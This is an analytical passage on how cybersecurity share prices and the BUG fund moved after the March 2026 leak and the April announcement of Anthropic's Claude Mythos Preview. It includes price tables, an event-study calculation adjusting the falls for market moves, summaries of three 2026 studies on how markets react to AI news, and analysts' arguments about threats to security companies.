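IHAK, which has a wider range of holdings than BUG, supposedly fell by 4.5% as well. Circlo gives that figure, and Claw Times attributes it to CNBC. IHAK would normally fall less than BUG on this kind of news, so CNBC might have attached BUG's number to the wrong fund, but the figure is possible. In early March about a quarter of IHAK was in government contractors and makers of network equipment. If none of those had moved on the Friday, the rest of the fund would have needed to fall by 6% on average to produce a loss of 4.5%. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto,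 Zscaler and SentinelOne lost about that much, and Okta and Tenable lost more. If the contractors and equipment makers fell with the wider market, the rest could have fallen a little less. Both reports may well be correct, but the BUG figure is safer to use because the readings from earlier in the day are consistent with it.

BUG closed on Friday at its lowest level since November 2023, down more than 21% for the year, according to Bloomberg. CSIS had also reported that the fund fell to its lowest level since November 2023 in February. Both statements can be true if BUG closed on Friday below its 23 February close of $24.30.

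However, the fund's two best-known holdings closed on 27 March above their late-February lows, CrowdStrike by about 5.5% and Palo Alto by nearly 4%. Other holdings must therefore have pulled the fund to its new low, and some had been falling for weeks. Tenable lost 13% between 6 March and 26 March, before the Fortune articles appeared, and then another 9.6% in a day. The record low resulted partly from the leak and partly from a decline already under way.

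Weekly figures also mix losses from before and after the news of the leak. AllMind's *Wolfe Research upgrades CrowdStrike stock rating on valuation* puts CrowdStrike's loss at about 10.6% over the week "after leaked news of Anthropic’s model release". That is a fall of $43.73, from Monday's close of $413.31 to Friday's $369.58. Nearly half of it, $20.69, came by Thursday afternoon, hours before Fortune published the news.

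### Monday 30 March: the rebound and the Wolfe upgrade

Security shares rose on Monday 30 March, the next trading day. Of the four companies below, Palo Alto recovered most of Friday's loss, while Tenable and Fortinet recovered less than a third.

| Company | Close, 26 March | Close, 27 March | Close, 30 March | Monday's gain | Share of Friday's loss recovered on Monday | First close above 26 March |
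|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | $156.36 | $147.02 | $154.35 | 5.0% | 78% | 31 March |
| CrowdStrike | $392.62 | $369.58 | $380.06 | 2.8% | 45% | 1 April |
| Fortinet | $81.03 | $78.20 | $79.05 | 1.1% | 30% | 31 March |
| Tenable | $18.29 | $16.54 | $17.06 | 3.1% | 30% | 6 April |

Reports published during the session overstated the day's gains, just as Friday's had overstated some of the losses. *Cybersecurity Stock Pops as Analyst Highlights AI Advantage* (Horner, 2026) reported CrowdStrike up 3.6% at 10:09 a.m., and *CrowdStrike jumps as analyst flags 20% upside amid AI fears* (Ananthu, 2026) reported it up 4.6% at 11:43. The stock rose as much as 5.7% but lost about half of that gain by the close. Webull's *Cybersecurity Stocks Rebound After Selloff, But Losses Persist Across The Sector* reported intraday gains of 6.1% for Palo Alto and 2.2% for SentinelOne.

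That morning, Wolfe Research, an investment research firm, raised its rating on CrowdStrike's shares from "peer perform", meaning that it expected them to do about as well as those of similar companies, to "outperform". It set a price target of $450, 21.8% above Friday's close. The analyst was Alex Zukin, according to TheStreet Pro.

Wolfe's case rested partly on CrowdStrike's valuation, which AllMind summarises using enterprise value (the market value of a company's shares plus its debts minus its cash). After the fall, CrowdStrike's enterprise value was about 13 times the revenue Wolfe expected for 2027, compared with a three-year average of 15.5 times on the equivalent measure. It was about 40 times expected free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment), compared with an average of 50.5. A return to these averages would raise the company's value by 19% and 26% respectively.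 Wolfe's target lies between the two, so investors would not have to value CrowdStrike more generously than they had in the recent past. But the target depended on CrowdStrike achieving the expected revenue and cash flow, which some of Friday's sellers presumably doubted it would.

Wolfe also cited faster growth and wider profit margins. Horner adds that Wolfe expected CrowdStrike to benefit from the disruption AI was causing, and that its reasons for buying the share included Anthropic's new model, news of which had pushed the price down on Friday.

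Even after the upgrade, Wolfe was more cautious about CrowdStrike than most analysts. AllMind's *CrowdStrike Just Got a Fresh Vote of Confidence on Wall Street* gives analysts' average price target as $492. Citizens, another firm, had a target of $550.

The upgrade cannot account for the whole rebound either. Palo Alto's shares rose nearly twice as much as CrowdStrike's, although Wolfe had not upgraded Palo Alto. Fortinet and Tenable also rose without an upgrade. Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, may have helped its shares by buying about $10 million of them during the dip, a purchase reported by MarketWatch, according to VPN Central.

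Tenable took the longest to recover its loss. It slipped again on Tuesday and did not close above its pre-leak price until Monday 6 April, the day before Anthropic officially announced the model.

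## 7 to 10 April 2026: the official announcement, a rise and a second fall

Anthropic officially announced the model, as Claude Mythos Preview, on Tuesday 7 April, twelve days after the leak. CrowdStrike's shares had already recovered from the leak and closed at $398.61 on Monday. (CrowdStrike's prices here are again from before the four-for-one split.) The announcement gave investors far more reason than the leaked draft to believe that the model could do what Anthropic said, yet CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both rose on Tuesday afternoon, before falling two days later.

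### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes AI models that can "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". In a few weeks of use, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In February, the count for Claude Opus 4.6 had been a little over 500. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws, and wrote many of the exploits, without human steering.

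Anthropic described three cases in which the developers had already released a fix:

- OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, had contained a flaw for 27 years. An attacker could crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- FFmpeg, which a great many programs use to handle video, had contained one for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without noticing anything wrong.
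- In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

As in the FFmpeg case, a testing tool can run a faulty line repeatedly and miss the fault. In the invented accounting program, the missing length check does no harm until somebody sends a name that is too long.

Outsiders could check these three cases, but they had to take Anthropic's word for the total of thousands, because most of the flaws had no fix yet and publishing them would have helped attackers. For many of these, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of a document. Changing one word of the text changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. Once Anthropic releases the full description of a flaw, anyone can recompute the code and confirm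 that the description existed on 7 April, though this doesn't prove that the flaw is serious.

Anthropic called the flaws zero-days, meaning that the software's developers hadn't known about them. It did not claim in the announcement that attackers had found any of them. Many people use the word for flaws that criminals are already exploiting, so a headline about "thousands of zero-days" can easily give that impression.

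Anthropic gave a warning similar to the one in the leaked draft: it expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long, including some who might not be careful with them. Citing Axios, Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that Anthropic had privately told senior US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year.

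### Who could use the model

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it intended to test them on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. In the meantime, it gave selected organisations access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. After the leak, Kawa had guessed that security companies would get the model early. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks did, but they were the only launch partners whose main business is security. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name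 them in the announcement. Some press reports gave the combined total as "around 40" companies, but it was over 50.

Participants would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own important systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected the work to include penetration testing (staged break-ins), testing finished programs without access to their source code, and securing endpoints. Under those terms CrowdStrike could look for flaws in its own sensor, which runs on very many computers. A separate licence to sell Mythos to CrowdStrike's customers would probably be worth more to shareholders.

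Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or less than $2 million per organisation on average. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Reading a million tokens of code and writing 100,000 tokens about it would cost $37.50. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source groups, with $2.5 million going to the security projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

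Many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. Anthropic doesn't say which ones, but CrowdStrike or Palo Alto may well have had access to the model on 27 March, when investors sold shares in both companies because they feared it.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of this class, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Organisations that already had Mythos Preview received a separate model, Claude Mythos 5, so they kept an advantage in security work. On 6 October Anthropic made that advantage less exclusive by expanding a programme through which security professionals can apply for its most capable models with fewer restrictions. Glasswing members moved into one of the programme's three tiers.

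### Tuesday and Wednesday: the partners rise

The table shows each day's change from the previous close.

| Company | Launch partner | Tue 7 April | Wed 8 April | Thu 9 April | Fri 10 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Yes | +6.2% | +0.8% | −7.5% | −4.0% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Yes | +4.9% | +2.3% | −3.9% | −6.7% |
| SentinelOne | No | n/a | n/a | −5.4% | n/a |
| Akamai | No | −0.6% | +1.9% | −5.5% | −16.7% |
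| Cloudflare | No | n/a | about −2% | −8.6% | down over 13% at midday |
| Zscaler | No | n/a | n/a | −11.4% | n/a |

The figures for CrowdStrike and Palo Alto are calculated from Stoculator's daily prices, and Akamai's from Stoculator's *Akamai Technologies, Inc. (AKAM) NASDAQ*. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* gives the Thursday figures for the other three.

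Nolan's article on Project Glasswing appeared at 2:00 p.m. New York time on Tuesday, with two hours of trading left. CrowdStrike closed at $423.23, within 50 cents of its high for the day. Malik (2026), in *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge*, called Tuesday the stock's best day in more than six months and noted that Anthropic's announcements usually had the opposite effect.

On Monday CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it would spend up to another $500 million buying back shares, which tends to support the price. If the buyback had been the main reason for Tuesday's gain, one would expect at least part of that gain to have come by the opening bell. But the share opened slightly lower and rose only afterwards. Palo Alto also opened slightly down and rose during the session.

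Companies that were not launch partners did less well. Cloudflare opened on Tuesday at $211.00 and closed at $216.29, according to Equibles' *Cloudflare, Inc*, a gain of 2.5%. Akamai lost 0.9% in the same session, while the launch partners CrowdStrike and Palo Alto gained 6.4% and 5.1%. Cloudflare also trailed CrowdStrike when measured from Thursday 2 April, the last session before the Easter weekend, when it closed at $211.69, according to StatMuse. From that day's close to Tuesday's, Cloudflare gained 2.2% and CrowdStrike 6.0%.

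Trading volume also suggests that investors were reacting to the partner list. Between Monday and Tuesday, volume nearly tripled in CrowdStrike, from 1.6 million shares to 4.6 million, and rose by 80% in Palo Alto, but fell slightly in Akamai.

Four companies are too few to draw a conclusion from, and the two that weren't on the list are unusual security companies. Both earn much of their money from delivering websites, so a new way of finding software flaws affects less of their business. A company's absence from the list also doesn't prove that Anthropic had turned it away, since it could have been among the 40 or so unnamed organisations. But investors on Tuesday knew only the names on the list.

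Prices rose further at Wednesday's open, after the United States announced a temporary ceasefire with Iran overnight. CrowdStrike opened 4% up at $439.99 and reached $449.90, but closed at $426.51, 3% below its opening price. Palo Alto kept more of its gain. It traded at $178.30 during the day, its highest price since January according to Trading Economics' *Palo Alto Networks Stock Price Hits 9-week High* (2026), and closed at $173.78.

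### Thursday and Friday: the second fall

Security shares fell heavily on Thursday even though the main American share indexes rose. Zscaler closed at $122.21, Cloudflare at $193.15 and SentinelOne at $12.78. Shares in software companies that do security as a sideline also fell. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, lost 11.8%, and ServiceNow, which automates office processes, lost 7.9%.

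CRN attributed the fall to Tuesday's news about Mythos Preview, citing reports by Reuters and Barron's. But there was other news, including doubts about the ceasefire, a broker's downgrade of Zscaler, and Wednesday's launch of Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, a hosting service that competes with part of what Cloudflare and Akamai offer.

As in March, several widely read figures were taken mid-session. Reuters' *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* reported Zscaler down 8.8%, and Cloudflare, Okta, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne down between 4.9% and 6.5%. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both closed with larger losses than that. The headline of 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Real Reason Cloudflare Is Down 11% Today* (2026) overstates the day's loss, which was 8.6% at the close.

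Being a launch partner gave little visible protection on Thursday. Palo Alto, a partner, had the smallest loss of the six companies in the table, but CrowdStrike, also a partner, lost more than SentinelOne, its closest competitor in the table, which was not a named partner. CrowdStrike also lost more than it had gained on Tuesday and closed at $394.68, below its price before the announcement.

Palo Alto lost another 6.7% on Friday, which took it below its pre-announcement price. It had been down as much as 9.4% during the session. CrowdStrike fell as much as 7.7% and recovered about half of that. Investors traded 8.9 million CrowdStrike shares and 15.5 million Palo Alto shares that day, more than on the day after the leak.

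Akamai and Cloudflare had the worst losses on Friday. Akamai fell 16.7%, from $109.61 to $91.35, and its trading volume was more than two and a half times Thursday's. Webhosting.today's *Anthropic's managed agents launch sent Fastly down 18%, Akamai 12%* (2026) reports a close of about $95.99 and a loss of 12%. The stock traded at that price on Friday but fell further before the close.

Cloudflare's closing loss on Friday is less certain. Suresh (2026), in *NET Stock Heads For Worst Drop In Over 2 Years*, reported that the stock was down more than 13% shortly after noon and heading for its worst day since 3 May 2024. Its lowest trading price in April was $164.05, according to StatMuse. That is 15.1% below Thursday's close, so Friday's loss can't have been greater. A closing loss of about 14%, to a price near $166, would fit both figures, but neither confirms it.

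Between Monday's close and Friday's, CrowdStrike lost 4.9%, Palo Alto 3.8% and Akamai 20.3%. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto, both Glasswing partners, fell much less than Akamai, but this is weak evidence that the partnership benefited them, because nearly all of Akamai's loss came after the launch of Managed Agents.

### How the second fall compares with the first

From the close on Wednesday 8 April to the close on Friday 10 April, CrowdStrike lost 11.1% and Palo Alto 10.4%. Each had lost about 6% on 27 March, so the second fall was nearly twice as large. Both shares still closed higher on 10 April than on 27 March, because Palo Alto had gained 18% and CrowdStrike 15% between 27 March and 8 April.

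Palo Alto traded at $145.93 at one point on 27 March, according to Trading Economics. It closed at $166.99 on 9 April, 14.4% above that price and 13.6% above its 27 March close. By the close on Friday 10 April, its gain since the 27 March close had shrunk to 5.9%.

| Company or fund | Close, 27 March | Close, 9 April | Close, 10 April | Change, 27 March to 10 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | $147.02 | $166.99 | $155.73 | +5.9% |
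| CrowdStrike | $369.58 | $394.68 | $379.02 | +2.6% |
| BUG | $23.15 to $24.06 | n/a | $23.30 | between −3.2% and +0.6% |
| Akamai | $114.50 | $109.61 | $91.35 | −20.2% |

The BUG fund did not share the two companies' gains. It probably closed 2% to 3% lower on 10 April than on 27 March. MarketBeat's *Global X Cybersecurity ETF (BUG) Chart & Stock Price History* shows it rising 4.85% to $24.43 on Monday 13 April, so it closed at $23.30 on Friday 10 April. The 27 March close is an estimate. Bloomberg reported that the fund was down more than 21% for the year that day, and MarketBeat's figures imply that it began the year at about $30.46, so it closed at or below $24.06. It can't have closed below $23.15, its lowest price in the year to 30 October 2026 according to Fund Library's *Global X Cybersecurity ETF*. The 2% to 3% range assumes that Bloomberg would have written "22%" if the loss had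 been that large.

Akamai accounts for much of the difference. If its weight in BUG was still about 8%, as at the end of February, its 20.2% fall took 1.6% off the fund between the two dates. The gains in Palo Alto and CrowdStrike added back only about 0.8%. Judged by the fund, cybersecurity shares were slightly lower after the second fall than after the first, but shares in Palo Alto and CrowdStrike, the two best-known companies, were higher. Akamai's trouble that week may have had more to do with website hosting than with software flaws.

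BUG closed on Friday 10 April within 1% of its lowest price in the year to 30 October. CrowdStrike rose 6.1% on Monday 13 April and closed above its 8 April price on 20 April. Palo Alto did so on 21 April. Akamai gained 3.9% on 13 April but lost 6.4% the next day, and did not get back to its 8 April price until 5 May.

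## How much of the falls Anthropic's news explains

On 27 March, the first trading day after the leak, the BUG fund fell 4.5%. The S&P 500 fell 1.7% the same day, to 6,368.85, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026). Investors were selling shares of all kinds because of the war with Iran, so BUG would probably have fallen somewhat even if Fortune had not reported on Claude Mythos. Researchers use an event study to separate the effect of news from that of the wider market. They estimate how a share would normally have moved, given what the market did that day, and treat the difference as the possible effect of the news.

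### How an event study works

The standard formula is:

AR = R − (a + βRm)

R is the share's return that day, the percentage change in its price, and Rm is the market's return. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 typically falls 1.5% when the market falls 1%. The small term a is the share's average daily return after removing the market's influence. The expected return is a + βRm, and AR, the market-adjusted return, is R minus the expected return.

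Researchers normally estimate a and β from a period that ends before the event, so that the event doesn't affect the estimates. A simpler version sets a to 0 and β to 1, which means subtracting the market's return from the share's.

Stock Analysis listed BUG's beta as 0.85 at the end of February. The fund's expected return on 27 March was therefore 0.85 × −1.7%, or −1.4%, and its market-adjusted return was −3.1%. With a beta of 1, the market-adjusted return would have been −2.8%. BUG had lost 26.55% in the year to 27 February, only about 0.12% per trading day, so leaving out the intercept, a, makes little difference.

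The researcher must also choose an event window, the days over which to add up the returns. A short window can miss a slow reaction, but a long one includes more unrelated news. The result for April depends on this choice. CrowdStrike fell 7.5% on 9 April, but over the three days from Anthropic's official announcement on 7 April it lost only 1.0%, and Palo Alto Networks gained 3.1%.

### The falls compared with the market

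The table applies both versions of the formula to BUG. The S&P 500 figure for 20 February is an assumption that the index moved no more than 1% in either direction. For 9 April, the table uses three of BUG's large holdings, Palo Alto, Akamai and CrowdStrike, in place of the whole fund. They made up about 24% of BUG at the end of February, and their average loss, weighted by their size in the fund, was 5.2%.

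| Date | BUG | S&P 500 | Adjusted, β = 1 | Adjusted, β = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | −4.9% | −1% to +1% (assumed) | about −4% to −6% | about −4% to −6% |
| 23 February | −5.0% | −1.0% | −4.0% | −4.1% |
| 27 March | −4.5% | −1.7% | −2.8% | −3.1% |
| 9 April | −5.2% (three holdings) | up | a loss of over 5.2% | a loss of over 5.2% |

The market explains about a third of the fall on 27 March and about a fifth of the fall on 23 February. It explains none of the fall on 9 April, because the main indexes rose that day and security shares would normally have risen with them. The two betas give similar results on all three dates.

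In raw returns, BUG lost nearly as much on the day after the leak as on either day of the February fall. Adjusted for the market, its loss after the leak was clearly smaller than its loss on the second day in February, even though the February fall followed the launch of a much less capable product.

### The falls compared with other software shares

Subtracting the S&P 500's return from that of security shares shows whether they did worse than shares in general, while subtracting a software fund's return shows whether they did worse than other software shares. If Anthropic's news made investors sell all software companies, the second calculation removes that shared loss even though the news caused it. A small result would then mean only that security shares fell about as much as other software shares.

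The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV), the best-known software fund, was down 3.7% on the morning of 9 April, according to Investing.com's *Software stocks selloff* (2026), published at 10:20 a.m. New York time. In Reuters' mid-session report that day, Cloudflare, Okta, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne were down between 4.9% and 6.5%, about 1 to 3 percentage points more than the fund. Zscaler was down 8.8%, about 5 points more. These comparisons are rough, because the two reports may not have used prices from the same minute and the security shares later fell further. They suggest that more than half of the early loss in the first four shares was common to software companies. Palo Alto is among IGV's larger holdings, so subtracting the fund's loss also removes a little of the security industry's own loss.

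For 27 March, the Nasdaq composite, which is heavy in technology shares, is a partial substitute. It fell 2.1%, which is 2.4 points less than BUG. Stock Analysis' *iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV)* gives IGV a beta of 1.20, so software shares would be expected to fall about 2.0% from the market's fall alone. If they fell by that much, BUG fell 2.5 points more. A larger fall in software shares would shrink the gap.

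### Other news on the same days

The timing of the fall on 20 February strongly suggests that Anthropic's announcement caused it. Security shares began falling within minutes of the announcement. Palo Alto's weak results and an update to Google's Gemini model had both come out earlier in the week, so neither explains a fall that began on Friday afternoon.

The leak offers no such clue, because it became public after trading had closed and Friday's opening prices reflected it together with everything else that had happened overnight. Oil prices rose again, and the S&P 500 was on its way to a fifth losing week in a row, its longest run since 2022 according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Reels as Iran War Shatters Its Portfolio Defenses* (2026). Bonds also fell, pushing the yield on 30-year US government debt towards 5%. Higher yields make distant profits worth less today, and shares in companies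 such as CrowdStrike are priced largely on distant profits. The war may therefore have hurt security shares more than their usual beta would predict, in which case the adjusted loss of about 3% overstates the effect of the leak.

CommBank's *Wall Street cops biggest fall since Iran conflict as Nasdaq enters correction* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 also fell 1.7% on 26 March, the day before the leak, again because of the war. Fortinet rose 2.7% that day and fell 3.5% the next, although the market fell by the same amount on both days. This suggests that something other than the market pushed Fortinet down on the Friday, and the leak is the obvious candidate. But Fortinet is only one company, and some investors may have been selling after Thursday's rise.

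9 April is the hardest day to explain. CRN blamed Mythos Preview, but CrowdStrike and Palo Alto had risen when Anthropic announced it two days earlier. Investors may have changed their minds after reading more about the model. They also had several new reasons to sell by Thursday:

- The ceasefire between the United States and Iran looked uncertain, though this is a weak explanation for a fall in software on a day when the wider market rose.
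- The brokerage BTIG had downgraded Zscaler, which had the largest loss of the six security companies whose figures CRN and the daily price records supply.
- Meta had unveiled a new AI model.
- Anthropic had launched Claude Managed Agents.
- Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against shares, wrote that Anthropic was "eating" the lunch of Palantir, a data-analysis company. Palantir's shares fell 7%.

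Even the worry about Mythos was partly about software in general. *Software stocks selloff* quotes Kawaljeet Saluja, an analyst at Kotak Institutional Equities, who saw the model's test results as a threat to IT services companies that write software for clients. Mythos had scored 17 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests working at a computer's command line, and 13 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing problems in real code. However, Saluja noted that few people outside Anthropic had been able to try the model.

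The losses that day fit the broader explanation better. The data company Snowflake fell more than CrowdStrike or Cloudflare. A model that finds security flaws gives investors little reason to sell Snowflake, but a general fear that AI companies will take over software would explain the falls in all three.

### Whether the falls were unusually large

Share prices move every day without obvious news, so a market-adjusted loss means little until compared with the share's normal movements. V-Lab's *Global X Cybersecurity ETF GARCH Volatility Analysis*, from New York University's Stern School of Business, forecasts BUG's volatility from its past returns, giving more weight to recent ones. The forecast for 20 February was 31.3% a year. A year has about 252 trading days, so dividing by the square root of 252 gives a typical daily move of about 2.0%.

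The 4.9% fall on Friday 20 February was therefore about two and a half times the typical move. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a move that large in either direction would occur on roughly one day in 80, but in practice large moves are more common than that. They also tend to come in clusters, which V-Lab's formula allows for. Adding Friday's fall to the formula raises the typical move for Monday 23 February to about 2.3%, which makes Monday's 5.0% fall slightly less surprising than Friday's.

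The evidence for 27 March is weaker. In early March AlphaQuery, a market-data site, put BUG's volatility over the previous 150 trading days at 28.3% a year, or about 1.8% a day. Part of that comes from movements in the whole market, which the event study has already removed. If the S&P 500 typically moved 1% a day, BUG's own moves would typically be about 1.6%, and the adjusted loss of 3.1% would be about twice that. The loss only just meets a common test for statistical significance, which is that a result be about twice its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. On a bell curve, a move of that size would happen about once a month.

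The loss would also fail the test if security shares had become more volatile by late March, and there are signs that they had. BUG moved by more than 4% on four of the 21 trading days that MarketBeat lists between 13 April and 13 May. One of those moves was a fall of 4.45% on 23 April, almost the same size as the fall after the leak. The fund's typical daily move in that period was about 2.6%, so an adjusted loss of 3.1% would be unremarkable.

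The BUG fund held 30 companies in February, but their losses on one bad day for the industry are close to a single observation. The same investors were reacting to the same news, often by selling the whole fund.

The choice of dates is also a problem. People examine 20 February, 27 March and 9 April because security shares fell on those days. A fair test would cover every day on which Anthropic published something important about hacking, including 5 February, when it published its results for Opus 4.6, and 7 April, when CrowdStrike and Palo Alto rose.

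### Research on other AI announcements

Averaging over many events helps with both problems, because unrelated news should partly cancel out and the researcher can choose the dates without looking at prices. Three studies from 2026 examine how share prices react to AI news. None of them tests the Mythos leak or the official announcement, but each is relevant to interpreting the price moves on those days.

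The largest is by Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models, to measure the weekly growth of AI use. They calculated each American company's "AI beta", which measures how its shares move when AI use grows faster or slower, after allowing for movements in the market. Each week they sorted the companies by AI beta into five groups of about 680.

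Borri and colleagues next looked at 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From the day of a release to five trading days later, shares in the group with the highest AI betas beat those in the lowest group by an average of 1.7 percentage points, a statistically strong result. Adjusting for other differences between the groups, such as company size and recent price trends, reduced the gap to 0.9 points, which is significant only by a looser standard. For 36 releases by other companies, the adjusted gap was about 0.25 points and could easily be due to chance.

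Releases by leading AI companies seem to change which shares investors want, but the average effect is modest. An adjusted loss of 3% or more in one industry on one day is large by comparison, though the two figures measure different things. The study compares broad groups of companies, some of which gain from AI, and a gap of 0.9 points doesn't show whether the lowest group fell or just rose more slowly. Security companies are also hard to place in the study, since its industry figures include them in high technology, where positive and negative AI betas offset each other and the average is close to zero.

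The list of releases ends on 5 March 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so it excludes the leak, which came three weeks later. The study's six-day window for the Gemini update of 19 February runs until 26 February and includes both days of the fall that followed Claude Code Security. The study would therefore count any effect of Anthropic's tool as an effect of Google's model.

Borri and colleagues also found that the gap between the groups began before the release date. Investors may hear about models early or guess that they are coming. Mythos is an extreme case because the press described it twelve days before Anthropic announced it. A list of official announcements would date the event to 7 April, when CrowdStrike and Palo Alto rose, and miss the leak.

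Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, studied Anthropic news that concerned a different industry. In February, the company had promoted Claude as a way to modernise COBOL programs. Gong compared eight companies that earn money from maintaining or replacing COBOL systems, including IBM and Accenture, with 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that rely on them. As a benchmark, Gong used seven large software and infrastructure companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce and Snowflake, instead of the whole market.

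Gong dated the main event to 24 February. From the day before to the day after, the eight service companies lost 6.4% relative to the benchmark, and the financial companies lost 2.6%. If the window starts on 24 February, the service companies' loss shrinks to 0.9% and the financial companies show a small gain. Nearly all of the fall came on 23 February, the day IBM lost more than 13%. The service companies did worst in every window, so Gong considers the pattern stable, but the size of the effect depends almost entirely on that one day.

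Subtracting the price changes of software shares can also understate the damage from the news, and Gong's benchmark may be an example. Trading volume rose almost as much in the seven benchmark companies as in the eight service companies, which suggests that the news affected the benchmark companies too. If it lowered their prices, the study understates the damage to the service companies. A comparison of BUG with IGV on 9 April would have the same problem if the news also lowered IGV.

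Gong found that how often a company mentioned old systems in its official filings did not reliably predict its loss. Whether it made its money from servicing them was a better predictor, though with only 31 companies that result is borderline. Similarly, the share of a security company's revenue that comes from finding flaws may predict its loss better than the fact that it belongs to the security industry. The losses on 27 March roughly fit this pattern, with Okta as the main exception.

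The third study, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), compares two Chinese models. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% around each release, but the companies hit hardest were different. In January 2025 DeepSeek R1 seemed to show that developers could build good models with far less computing power, and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17.0%. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was about as capable as the leading models but not especially cheap. Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while two rival Chinese AI companies, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Which companies fall can therefore be better evidence of what investors feared than the size of the overall fall.

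The DeepSeek case also shows that investors can react late. The company released R1 on 20 January, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after people had tried the model and published analyses of it. A two-day delay between the Mythos announcement and the fall of 9 April is therefore plausible. But a researcher who allows for delays can nearly always find a bad day after an announcement and wrongly attribute it to the announcement.

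Taboga did not adjust the returns for the market, and warns that they are not even upper limits on the effect of the releases, because other news might have pushed prices up at the same time and hidden part of the damage. The same applies to security shares. If buyers on 27 March thought a war with Iran would bring more cyberattacks and more spending on defence, BUG would have fallen by more than 4.5% without their buying, and the adjusted loss of about 3% would understate the effect of the leak.

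## Why investors saw a threat and what analysts answered

Share prices can show how far investors marked security companies down, but not what they feared. In March and April 2026 investors and commentators gave four main reasons to sell:

- AI models would replace products that find flaws.
- Cheap AI would force security companies to lower their prices.
- Attackers would use AI to defeat the products that customers already owned.
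- AI companies would sell security directly and take a share of customers' budgets.

A good answer to one of these concerns can fail to address another. Few listed companies depend on code scanners, for example, but that won't reassure an investor who expects Anthropic to move on to other products.

### Replacing the products that find flaws

Valens Research's *Cybersecurity’s “moat” is starting to show cracks* (2026), published five days after the official announcement of Mythos Preview, argued that AI could replace some of what security companies sell. Much of the industry earns its money by spotting what customers have missed. If a model finds hidden flaws faster than people and older scanners do, companies that sell testing, code review and vulnerability discovery will struggle to charge premium prices. Valens Research called this an existential threat to parts of the industry, but expected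 today's biggest companies to win because they already reach so many customers.

Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) cites Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading. He said that if Mythos was exposing flaws that had existed for years, current software was weak and AI was gaining on the older companies that make it. But weak software also gives customers a reason to buy protection, so only his second point clearly counts against security companies.

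The German investment bank Berenberg responded in a research note that Sharecast News quoted on 27 March, the day after the leak. It put application security, the category that includes Claude Code Security, at about 1.2% of the total addressable market, meaning everything customers might spend on security products. It also distinguished code scanners from runtime products such as firewalls. The bank called the sell-off "harsh", but made an exception for Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, for which it thought the news was "not positive".

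The 1.2% therefore leaves out some of the revenue at risk, because it covers only application security and Berenberg's three exceptions work in vulnerability management. Berenberg also underrated the model. The bank expected incremental advances and saw nothing new in principle, but eleven days later Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws.

Forrester's *Project Glasswing Shows That AI Will Break The Vulnerability Management Playbook* explains how such a model could hurt a company like Tenable. Conventional scanners depend on the public CVE catalogue, which Forrester thought was already close to exhaustion. It also thought that approved partners and software makers might set up their own closed catalogue, which would disrupt the scanners and favour AI-based tools. A second Forrester post on Glasswing predicts that the details that help customers judge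 new flaws will take months to appear, while scanners keep ranking risks from an incomplete list. It warns any vendor that finds flaws without fixing them that "your business model has an expiration date".

The Bear Cave, an investment newsletter, reached a similar view after interviewing more than a dozen experts. One of them, Arpan Punyani of the investment firm Garuda Ventures, said Qualys, Tenable and Rapid7 "feel genuinely at risk". The newsletter still saw enormous opportunities for many other security companies, because customers were moving money into security.

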